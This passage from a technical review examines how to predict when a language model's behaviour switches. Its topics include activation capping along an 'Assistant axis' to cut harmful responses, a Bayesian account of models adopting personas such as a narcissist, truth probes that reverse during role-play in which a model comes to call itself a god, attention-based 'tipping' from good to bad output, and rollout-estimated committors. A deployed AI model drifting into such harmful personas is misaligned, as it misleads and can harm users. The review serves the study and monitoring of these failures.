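Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which was close to the average for the default persona. They applied the cap at eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

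Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same scores, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. Capping along the first principal component was less effective.

The threshold does not carry over to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two English runs agreed at 0.97 and two Swahili runs at 0.89, so noise explains only a small part of the difference. In each of the 30 other languages, the default persona's average projection was below the English threshold, so a cap set at that threshold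 would alter even ordinary responses in those languages. The choice of axis mattered less for steering. Pushing the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing it along the English axis.

### Predicting how much context a switch takes

The Assistant Axis gives a position but no rule for when a switch will happen. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule for one kind of context. They showed a model $N$ questions of the form "would you say this?", each with the answer a certain persona would give, and then asked a new one. The personas included a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers measured the probability of the persona's answer as $N$ grew, while also steering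 the model along a contrast direction with strength $m$.

Their theory treats the model's answer as the result of Bayesian updating between two hypotheses, $c$ (answer as the persona) and $c'$ (don't). Write $o$ for the odds of $c$ against $c'$ after context $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log o = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sigma(\log o)$$

The first term, a constant $b$, is the preference before any examples. It is negative for a persona that the model does not normally adopt.

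The second term is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, it would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier measurements of language models suggest that later examples count for less, with the contribution of the $n$-th falling as $A n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

$$\int_0^N A n^{-\alpha}\, dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

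Steering enters through the assumption that log-odds are a linear function of the activation. Adding $m$ times the contrast direction then shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit of strength, $a$, whatever the context. Together,

$$\log o = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

(An intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign inside $\sigma$. The version here agrees with its definition of the odds and with its final model.)

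The switch point $N^*$ is the number of examples at which both hypotheses are equally likely, so $\log o = 0$. Rearranging gives

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This holds when $am + b$ is negative and $\gamma$ is positive. If $am + b$ is positive, then even with no examples the model already favours the persona.

Take the invented values $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The exponent is then 2, and $N^*$ is $4^2 = 16$ without steering, $3^2 = 9$ at $m = 1$ and $5^2 = 25$ at $m = -1$. The probability of the persona's answer changes as follows:

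| Examples, $N$ | $m = -1$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The log-odds in this model rise smoothly, so the probability never jumps. Without steering, it goes from 10% to 90% between about 3 and 38 examples, so the rise takes many more examples than came before it. Researchers often plot such results on a logarithmic axis, which would make the curve look more abrupt. When the persona starts out less likely, the switch is sharper relative to the number of examples before it. With $b = -40$, the switch point is at 1,600 examples and the same rise takes about 350 examples.

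#### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas and up to 128 examples. They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each persona, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and for switch points it was 0.97.

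| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for switch points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It fell to 0.87 for personas that the model already tended to adopt, such as an interest in science.

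These predictions are good, but they were fairly easy to make. Each held-out group consisted of two or three neighbouring steering strengths, and the fit usually included strengths on both sides, at every value of $N$. The test is therefore mostly interpolation, and does not show that a fit to short contexts can predict a switch in much longer ones. Any smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 in about the right place should also give high correlations.

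Each data point was the mean probability over 100 random sequences of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits such averages better than it fits the raw data. The switch point therefore describes the average over many contexts and may poorly predict when behaviour will switch in any one conversation.

It also assumes just two hypotheses. It did well (a correlation of 0.96) in a test where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. That test had three possible answers but still only two hypotheses, normal labels and scrambled ones. Describing a conversation in which a model could drift towards any of several personas would require more than one log-odds value.

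The effect of steering was linear only for strengths up to about 3 in either direction for three personas and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some threshold, which differed between personas, the probability moved towards 50% even after many examples, as happens when steering damages a model. Steering typically worked well at only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. It had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, either because the contrast direction missed the relevant property or because the model did not represent that property linearly.

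The tests compare the formula with output probabilities, which is the main gap for someone looking for a summary coordinate. The theory implies that evidence from context should also move unsteered activations along the concept's direction, in step with $N^{1-\alpha}$, but the good fit to behaviour does not establish this. One exploratory result suggests caution. When Bigelow and colleagues rebuilt the contrast direction from prompts that already contained an example, its similarity to the original dropped suddenly, and steering with the new vector, scaled to the same length, had a weaker effect.

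### Why separating two behaviours is not measuring progress

A contrast direction can miss a quantity that decides the outcome if its average is the same in both finished behaviours. Suppose that typical A and B activations are $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and that the second entry temporarily departs from 0 during a switch. The model ends in B 90% of the time from $(5, 2)$, but only 10% of the time from $(5, -2)$. The contrast direction is $(10, 0)$, so $s$ is 0.5 at both points. The second entry is analogous to the water molecules around the pair of ions. A probe trained on the same finished examples could also miss the second entry.

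The direction can also reflect consequences of the switch. A model that has dropped its persona may then write in a different style, and if the B examples contain a lot of that style, $s$ will keep rising after the outcome is settled. Restarting the model from partial responses with the same $s$ can reveal both problems.

The average of a set of responses may fall between two modes even if no single response does. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One direction, associated with immersion in a character, was active in 8% of samples where the model answered as the default Assistant and in 91% to 100% of role-play samples, depending on the character. When it was active, its average strength was similar, at 52 for the Assistant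 and 55 to 70 for the characters. If it were active in half of a set of responses, the average would be about halfway between the two modes, although no single response was. In emotional conversations, Gemma entered the immersed mode at once, whereas Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues used a contrast direction between the Assistant and its characters only as a measuring scale.

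The meaning of a direction can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes/no questions. The probe worked well in an empty context, but after a few turns in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers scored as more factual than true ones. To get a more robust direction, they added opposite-day prompts to the training data. They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed.

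The model's answers also changed, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 78% to 0%. The reversal might therefore still be useful for tracking the role the model is playing, even though it ruins the direction as a measure of truth. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the scores shifted with the side the model was taking. But general and topical questions produced different scores at the same point in the same conversation, so the score depends on what researchers ask as well as on how far the switch has gone. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, and explicitly fictional stories caused much less change than role-play.

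Lampinen and colleagues also found that, in some conversations, steering the model the same way along one direction had opposite effects on its answers at different turns. They steered at tokens before the answer but took the probe readings at the answer itself, so the steering and probe results may have different causes.

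## Deriving the coordinate from how attention works

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to use the arithmetic of attention to derive both a summary coordinate and the value at which behaviour should switch, instead of fitting them to examples. They call a switch from desirable to undesirable output "tipping", and gave their first formula for it in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025).

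### The switch point for one attention head

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the newest token's vector with the vectors of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of those vectors, called the context vector, $c$. In a real model, learned matrices also transform the vectors. Huo and Johnson (2025), in *Capturing AI's Attention*, treat a head as a system of interacting spins, the tiny magnets of solid-state physics. Their worked examples leave out the learned matrices, so the next output is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with $c$.

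Suppose that the only candidates are a desirable output, $B$, and an undesirable one, $D$. The summary coordinate is the context vector's alignment with $D$ minus its alignment with $B$:

$$x = c \cdot D - c \cdot B = c \cdot (D - B)$$

The model produces $B$ while $x$ is negative and $D$ once $x$ is positive. The direction $D - B$ resembles a contrast direction, but here the theory also fixes the threshold at zero.

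The simplest case is uniform attention, in which every token has the same weight. After a prompt $P$ and $n$ outputs of $B$, the context vector is $(P + nB)/(n+1)$, so

$$x_n = \frac{P \cdot (D - B) + n\, B \cdot (D - B)}{n + 1}$$

Setting this to zero gives the switch point:

$$n^* = \frac{P \cdot (B - D)}{B \cdot (D - B)}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours $B$, and the denominator measures how far each new $B$ pushes the context towards $D$. If both are positive, the output tips from $B$ to $D$ after $n^*$ (rounded up) outputs of $B$. If the prompt already favours $D$, the first output is $D$. If the prompt favours $B$ and the denominator is negative, the output never tips.

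Take $P = (1, 1)$, $B = (1, 0)$ and $D = (1.2, -1.5)$. Then $B - D = (-0.2, 1.5)$, so the numerator is 1.3, the denominator is 0.2 and $n^*$ is 6.5. Seven $B$ outputs precede the first $D$:

| Output so far | $x$ | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.300 | B |
| 3 B | −0.175 | B |
| 6 B | −0.014 | B |
| 7 B | 0.013 | D |
| 7 B, 1 D | 0.288 | D |

The prompt weighs strongly against $D$, but its share of the context shrinks with every output. Each $B$ is slightly better aligned with $D$ than with $B$, and after seven $B$s these small contributions outweigh the prompt's. The first $D$ then raises $x$ sharply, and the output stays at $D$.

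$B$ can have a larger dot product with $D$ than with itself only if $D$ is longer than $B$, because no other vector of the same length as $B$ has as large a dot product with it. In the example, $D$ has length 1.92 and $B$ has length 1. Delayed tipping therefore could not happen if the candidate vectors had equal length.

### Softmax weights and several layers

Real attention weights are not uniform. A head exponentiates each comparison and divides by the total, an operation known as softmax. When the newest token is $B$, the prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{B \cdot P}$ and that of each $B$ to $e^{B \cdot B}$. The same algebra then gives

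$$n^* = \frac{P \cdot (B - D)}{B \cdot (D - B)}\, e^{B \cdot (P - B)}$$

In the example above, $B \cdot P$ and $B \cdot B$ are both 1, so the extra factor is 1 and the result doesn't change. With the prompt $(2, 1)$, uniform attention gives six $B$ outputs before the first $D$ and softmax gives 15. With $(0, 1)$, uniform attention gives eight and softmax gives three. The softmax result also depends on scale. Doubling every vector in the $(2, 1)$ case raises it from 15 to 301, while the uniform result stays at six.

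For a prompt of several tokens, the numerator becomes a sum over the tokens, each weighted by its own exponential. A token at right angles to both $B$ and $D$ contributes nothing. Johnson and Huo conclude that saying "please" to a language model should have a negligible effect on tipping, assuming that polite words have little to do with the topic. The formula leaves out token order, which can matter. In a toy example with a three-dimensional vocabulary, Huo and Johnson found that adding information about position gradually rotated the boundary between the outputs GOOD and EVIL until the output tipped.

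Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the derivation to many layers. They keep the residual stream but use one head per layer and drop the MLPs, the learned matrices and normalisation (the rescaling of activations to a standard size). Every position then holds a mixture of $P$ and $B$. If $f$ is the prompt's share of the mixture at the newest position, the output tips when $f$ falls below

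$$f^* = \frac{B \cdot (D - B)}{(P - B) \cdot (B - D)}$$

In the worked example, $f^*$ is 0.133. With a single head and no residual stream, the prompt's share is $1/(n+1)$, which first falls below $f^*$ at $n = 7$, as before. With the residual stream and uniform attention, the model tips after three $B$ outputs for one layer, nine for two and 19 for three. More layers delay the switch because each one carries more of the prompt to later positions.

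If attention stays uniform, the delay increases without limit as layers are added. If each position attends to only one or a few others, later layers do little mixing and the delay levels off. In Huo and Johnson's simulations of this second case, about five layers were enough to reproduce the behaviour of up to 20.

Johnson and Huo described the effect of depth differently in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025). They argued that having many layers makes tipping more likely, because the vectors for the prompt, $B$ and $D$ can move closer together as they pass through the network. The 2026 formula holds $B$ and $D$ fixed, so it omits this effect.

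### The tests on language models

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the softmax formula in February 2026 on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They tested each model on three loaded prompts, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", for a total of 18 combinations of model and prompt. A question about the capital of France was the control.

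For each prompt, they wrote six phrases of type $B$, such as "The Earth is round", and six of type $D$, such as "The Earth is flat", and used the same phrases for every model. They ran the phrases through the model and averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens and phrases of each type to get $B$ and $D$. To make a prediction, they generated the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and averaged the activations over the prompt and that token. If this average aligned at least as well with $D$ as with $B$, they predicted immediate tipping. Otherwise they applied the formula.

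They fitted no parameters to the outcomes, but they chose the phrases, the layer and the one-token rule. These choices matter. For example, activations from the first layer gave incorrect predictions.

The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, but this headline score does not measure how well it predicted the number of outputs before tipping. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 cases. A rule with that 72% accuracy would get 16 or more right by chance about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. They are not independent, because models in the same family share training data. Johnson and Huo report a much smaller probability, 0.0003, for 15 correct out of 16 after leaving out two cases near the boundary, but their calculation assumes a 50% chance of being right in each case.

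Only five of the 18 cases involved delayed tipping, the kind of switch a summary coordinate would have to predict. The formula made two errors across all 18 cases, so it classified at least three of those five correctly.

The July 2026 comparison by Huo and Johnson added three cases from Pythia-12B and scored 19 out of 21. The stated range of 124 million to 12 billion parameters therefore consists of six models near the bottom and Pythia-12B at the top.

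The predictions and the outcomes were also not measured independently. The main comparison identified the first undesirable output from the activations of the generated tokens, using the same geometry as the prediction, and the prediction already included the first generated token. A separate check on the six smaller models classified whole sentences by meaning. Its results matched the activation-based labels for whether undesirable content appeared at all in 16 of 18 cases. In both exceptions, the activations indicated undesirable content in text that had none, because of phrases such as "The Earth is not flat". This supports the activation-based labels for most of these prompts, but it does not independently test the predicted timing.

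Johnson and Huo also looked for signs of the mechanism in 207,443 commercial chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm (*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, 2026). A larger share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation raised the odds of an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.7), as did an undesirable message from the user just before it (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference. The formula implies this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that some conversations are more prone to undesirable content throughout. The analysis used labels on the text rather than activations, so it did not test the coordinate.

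### Whether one head can stand in for a network

GPT-2's smallest version has 144 heads, and the formula replaces them all with one "effective" head. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, independently tested the underlying physics on that model, but not the tipping formula. On 20 factual prompts, they calculated how strongly each head's output favoured a correct next word over a wrong one, and compared this with the whole model's preference.

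The best head had a correlation of −0.70, so it tended to push against the model's eventual preference. They describe this as strong support for the theory, but they picked the head from 144 candidates. If the heads were independent and unrelated to the output, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one had a correlation this strong. Removing the head also had little effect on the one prompt they tried, changing the gap between the two words from −0.85 to −0.88, while removing a head with low predictive correlation changed it to −1.72. They conclude that the output depends on many heads acting together, which makes it harder to justify a reduction to any single real head.

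Johnson and Huo reply that the effective head is a deliberate simplification. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) compares it to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation. They also argue that depth strengthens the mechanism, because the gaps between competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last. In Pythia-12B, $x$ was slightly negative in the early layers for the flat-Earth prompt and then grew to 405 times its early size. The growth was 327 to 405 times for the three contested prompts and 25 times for the control prompt about the capital of France. These are raw dot products, so larger activations in later layers can explain some of the growth, although the control suggests they do not explain all of it.

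Johnson and Huo also restored the missing parts, passing toy vectors through a complete transformer block with ten heads, normalisation and an MLP, using 50 random sets of weights. All 50 runs tipped, 40 of them at step five, compared with step four for attention alone. However, they built the attention matrices by adding a little noise to matrices that largely preserve the original dot products, so this is weak evidence about trained weights. In GPT-2, Huo and Johnson removed the MLPs and then normalisation as well. The output still fell into repetition each time, with different words. This shows that attention can produce repetition without MLPs or normalisation, but not that it explains a change from good advice to bad.

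### Greedy decoding, repetition and the choice of vectors

The derivation assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that successive $B$ outputs add nearly the same vector to the context. Small models under greedy decoding often meet both conditions. For example, the GPT-2 model in *Multispin Physics* switches from repeating one phrase to repeating another. Modern chatbots usually sample their tokens and rarely repeat a sentence many times, so the assumptions fit them less well.

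Johnson and Huo point out that tipping under greedy decoding cannot be due to chance, and they expect sampling to blur the transition without removing it. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random token choice is, for flat-Earth prompts in Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B. As the temperature rose, Pythia's output went from frozen through intermittent and complex patterns to noise. Llama's output became frozen again at intermediate temperatures before turning noisy. They consider both patterns consistent with their theory, but the experiment covered only one topic and did not predict switch points, so it does not establish that $n^*$ works when a model samples.

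They answer the repetition objection by saying that $B$ and $D$ can each represent a class of sentences with similar meanings. This works only if the sentences in a class also have similar vectors, and the failures on negation show that sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors too. The theory allows more complicated outputs, such as cycles between $B$ and $D$, but the main tests scored only the timing of the first $D$.

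The analyst's choice of phrases is a more immediate concern for anyone using the coordinate. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases per class, the 95% intervals for many individual cases included zero, so a different choice of phrases could change which output the coordinate favoured. However, the coordinate had the same sign in all six models for both the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts, and a separately written program with different phrases reproduced the basic alignment with $D$. The resulting direction also only partly overlapped with a known refusal direction. In Pythia-12B, the cosine similarity between the two was between 0.38 and 0.65 for the contested prompts and 0.04 for the control.

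A less visible choice was to use raw activations, without normalising their lengths. The condition for delayed tipping, $B \cdot D > B \cdot B$, depends on the lengths of the two averages. But these models normalise the final activation before converting it into next-token probabilities, which removes most of the information about its length. A longer average for the $D$ phrases therefore does not necessarily make the model more likely to write them.

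## Measuring the chance of each outcome from a partial response

The tipping formula predicts a switch from the geometry of attention. A more direct approach is to measure how likely each behaviour is from the point the model has reached. The committor, $q(x)$, is the probability that a system in state $x$ will reach behaviour B before behaviour A:

$$q(x) = P(\tau_B < \tau_A \mid X_0 = x)$$

Here $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the times when the system first enters A and B, so $q$ is 0 in A and 1 in B. *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning* (Li, Lin and Ren, 2019) uses this definition for molecules. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) traces the idea to Lars Onsager's work on whether a separated pair of ions recombines.

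Researchers who study rare events often regard the committor as the ideal reaction coordinate because, by definition, it passes the test that the distance between two ions failed. All states with $q = 0.5$ lead to B half the time, however else they differ, and knowing more about a state cannot improve the prediction of which behaviour comes first. According to *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024), researchers can also use transition path theory, a mathematical account of rare events, to calculate the rate of switching and the average duration of a switch from the committor.

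Even as an ideal, $q$ applies only to the chosen A and B, and it does not measure time, so a state that leads to B almost immediately and one that takes a thousand steps can both have $q = 0.9$. It also depends on every coordinate of the system, as *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* points out, so it is a target for a simple summary to approximate rather than a simple summary itself. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* disputes that $q$ is the perfect reaction coordinate, but says it should be nearly equivalent to the paper's preferred coordinate.

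### How the committor changes from step to step

Suppose that a system outside A and B moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x)$. If the description is Markov, the chance of reaching B first from $x'$ is $q(x')$, however the system got there. Averaging over the possible next states gives the backward equation:

$$q(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x)\, q(x')$$

The committor at the current state equals its average value one step later. For systems that move continuously, Li and colleagues express the same condition as a differential equation, which researchers can also solve by minimising an energy.

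A system with four states shows how to use the equation:

| State | Next state | Committor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stays in A | 0 |
| 1 | A with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.4 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 1 with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.7 | 0.795 |
| B | Stays in B | 1 |

The equations for the two middle states are

$$q(1) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4\, q(2), \qquad q(2) = 0.3\, q(1) + 0.7 \times 1$$

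Substituting the second equation into the first gives $q(1) = 0.12\, q(1) + 0.28$, so $q(1) = 0.28/0.88 = 0.318$ and $q(2) = 0.795$. Runs in state 2 move straight to B 70% of the time, but the committor of state 2 is higher than 0.70 because some runs that fall back to state 1 return and reach B later.

The backward equation also means that $q$ has no predictable trend along a run. From state 1, where $q$ is 0.318, it falls to 0 with probability 0.6 and rises to 0.795 with probability 0.4, so its expected next value is also 0.318. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Every run that finishes ends with $q$ at 0 or 1, so $q$ must change along the way, but its current value already accounts for any foreseeable rise.

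The martingale property limits how much $q$ moves in total but not when it moves. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) shows that the expected sum of its squared changes over a run is $q_0(1 - q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the starting value. For a start at 0.5, the sum is 0.25. One jump to 0 or 1 produces this sum, and so do 25 changes of about 0.1 each. The theory therefore allows both abrupt and gradual decisions, and telling them apart requires measurement.

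A trend does appear if researchers keep only the runs that ended in B. From state 2, 88% of those runs go straight to B and 12% go back to state 1, so the average value rises from 0.795 to 0.918 in one step. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for language models, that the chance of a correct ending, averaged over correct responses, never falls from one token to the next. The paper connects this result with the intuition that reasoning accumulates evidence. But the same would be true of a series of coin flips that happened to end with a majority of heads, so a rising average among successful runs is not evidence that the reasoning helped.

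### A partial response as a state

For a language model, A and B are usually sets of finished responses, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. This state is exactly Markov, so its committor is well defined. The outcome distribution in Forking Paths Analysis estimates a committor for each final answer. If some runs never finish, the committors for A and B sum to less than 1.

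Text only grows, so a run cannot return to an earlier prefix the way the four-state system returns to state 1. In principle, researchers could calculate the chance of each outcome by starting from all the finished responses and working backwards, averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on. They sample instead because there are far too many possible responses.

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter state, a single logical assertion, and models reasoning as movement between assertions. Easy steps connect assertions within a cluster, and rare hard steps lead from one cluster to another. With $K$ clusters of about $M$ assertions each, and hard steps whose probability is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the expected time to reach the goal grows roughly as $KM/\varepsilon$. This would produce long waits between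 short switches. However, the model is theoretical and treats the current assertion as the whole state, whereas a real language model's output also depends on the earlier text. Even within the theoretical model, the sequence of clusters alone is generally not Markov.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same final activation at their last token. Exceptions require either weights that have zero probability of arising from random initialisation and standard training, or design choices such as coarse rounding. The researchers found no matches in billions of comparisons across six models.

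In principle, then, one activation can identify the entire prefix and everything that follows from it, but in practice it generally does not serve as a Markov state. This is because a simple probe gives similar readings for nearby activations, which can come from texts with different chances of each outcome. Even the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover the text needs the activations at every position, not just the last.

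### The committor depends on the decoding rule

The committor of a prefix depends on the model and on how tokens are chosen. Suppose the next token settles the outcome, and the model gives probability 0.4 to a token that leads to B and 0.6 to one that leads to A. At temperature 1, the committor $q$ is 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers $q$ to 0.31. Greedy decoding always picks the token that leads to A, so $q$ is 0.

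Under greedy decoding every committor is 0 or 1, because each prefix has only one continuation. Zhang and colleagues point out that restarting greedy decoding partway through a greedy response reproduces the rest of it. The committor is therefore constant from the first token and cannot show when the model settled on its answer, so they measured $\delta$ instead.

The same text can also have quite different committors depending on which model continues it. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, part of the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written for the same problem, and Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose significantly.

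The committor is almost identical to the value function in reinforcement learning, which is the expected future reward from a state under a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. If the only reward is 1 for ending in B, the value function is the committor, the policy is the decoding rule, and the standard equation for the value function without discounting is the backward equation.

### Estimating the committor with rollouts

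A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given partial response. The basic estimate takes five steps:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the token limit and the labels for A and B.
2. Choose the partial responses to test, without looking at how the original runs ended.
3. Sample $N$ independent rollouts from each one.
4. Label every rollout and divide the number that reached B by $N$.
5. Report the standard error, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$.

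With 100 rollouts and a true committor of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Halving it takes 400 rollouts. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 rollouts per point, which gives a standard error of 0.044 at the same committor.

Studying only runs that ended wrongly can exaggerate how often continuing a response destroys a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tested 379 points in mathematical reasoning where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, would have answered correctly if stopped. Letting it continue lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. But at the 12 points whose original runs had ended wrongly, only 48% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98% at the other points.

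Sampling noise also makes states look more different than they are. Suppose researchers estimate the committor for many prefixes with the same value of a summary coordinate. The spread of the estimates combines real differences with binomial noise, as *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) notes for molecules. If the estimates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$, the variance of the true committors is approximately

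$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N\sigma_H^2 - \mu(1-\mu)}{N-1}$$

For example, with 20 rollouts per prefix, a mean of 0.5 and an observed standard deviation of 0.15, the true standard deviation is about 0.10. If the observed value were 0.11, noise alone would explain it.

Rollouts give poor estimates of probabilities near 0 and 1. In *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) worked with the log-odds of the committor $q$, $\ln[q/(1-q)]$, because the committor of a reaction with a high barrier is almost a step function. Their model's predictions agreed very well with repeated simulations from 442 molecular structures for committors between about 0.02 and 0.98. Outside that range, so few simulations reached the less likely state that the estimates clustered at a few values. Estimating very small probabilities requires special sampling methods.

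### Committors during reasoning

The chance of a correct answer can change erratically during a single response. Bachmann and colleagues tracked this chance in responses to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They kept only responses that ended with a correct answer, on problems that the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, the chance rose without significant falls in 15% to 45% of these responses, rose sharply at some point in 36% to 62%, and dropped sharply at some point in 5% to about 40%.

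Many of the sharp rises came at recognisable insights, such as noticing that a problem was symmetric, but others came at apparently trivial steps. In some responses the chance stayed near zero until the end. Bachmann and colleagues found that these were nearly always lucky guesses, where the final answer did not follow from the reasoning. This happened in 20% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from Qwen3-32B.

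On easier problems, the final outcome is often likely well before the response ends. *PS-PPO* (2026) sampled 32 rollouts from the halfway and three-quarter points of greedy responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Among the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that ended correctly, 83% had a rollout success rate of at least 80% at the halfway point, and 93% did at the three-quarter point. Many of these problems may have been easy for the model, so we cannot tell from these figures when, or whether, a switch took place.

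The committor can be high even when the model's current answer is wrong. In *Conserved Verdicts*, the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of the 379 points, telling the model that it had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong value. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it continued reasoning, almost exactly as often as without the false correction. A coordinate that tracked the immediate answer would have recorded a switch at these points, while the committor hardly changed.

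Comparisons between early and late positions can also mislead, because easy problems finish first. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy if stopped fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens among the runs still going at each length. The runs that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but losing the finished runs, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 24.4 points. The same problem would affect an average of committors, so researchers should follow a fixed group of runs.

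### Committors in masked diffusion models

In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed use of committors on generated text, a study of masked diffusion language models. These models start with a fixed number of masked positions and fill them in over a series of steps, in an order that depends on the decoder rather than from left to right. The state is the partly filled text, and B is a finished text that satisfies a constraint, such as containing certain words. Zhou and colleagues measured committors on this partial text rather than calculating them from activations.

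#### Two committors from the same text

The study is about classifier-free guidance, a technique for making the output follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the decoder computes scores for the candidate tokens both with the prompt, $\ell^c$, and without it, $\ell^u$, and then uses

$$\ell^c + w\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \ell^c - \ell^u$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' log-odds.) Zhou and colleagues wanted to know when the decoder could turn guidance off without losing anything.

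They defined a base committor, $q^0_t(x)$, as the chance of success if the remaining steps use no guidance, and a guided committor, $q^g_t(x)$, as the chance if guidance continues. The difference is the remaining value of guidance:

$$V_t(x) = q^g_t(x) - q^0_t(x)$$

If a half-finished text has a 90% chance of success with guidance and a 60% chance without it, the remaining value of guidance is 0.3. Both chances are committors for the same text, so the committor depends on the decoding rule.

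The commitment horizon, $a^*$, is the earliest step from which it is safe to turn guidance off. Let $S(t)$ be the success rate with guidance before step $t$ and none afterwards, and let $T$ be the final step. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$a^*_\varepsilon = \min\{t : S(s) \ge S(T) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \ge t\}$$

The condition has to hold at every later step as well, so a brief dip in the value of guidance does not count.

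#### When one step of guidance helps

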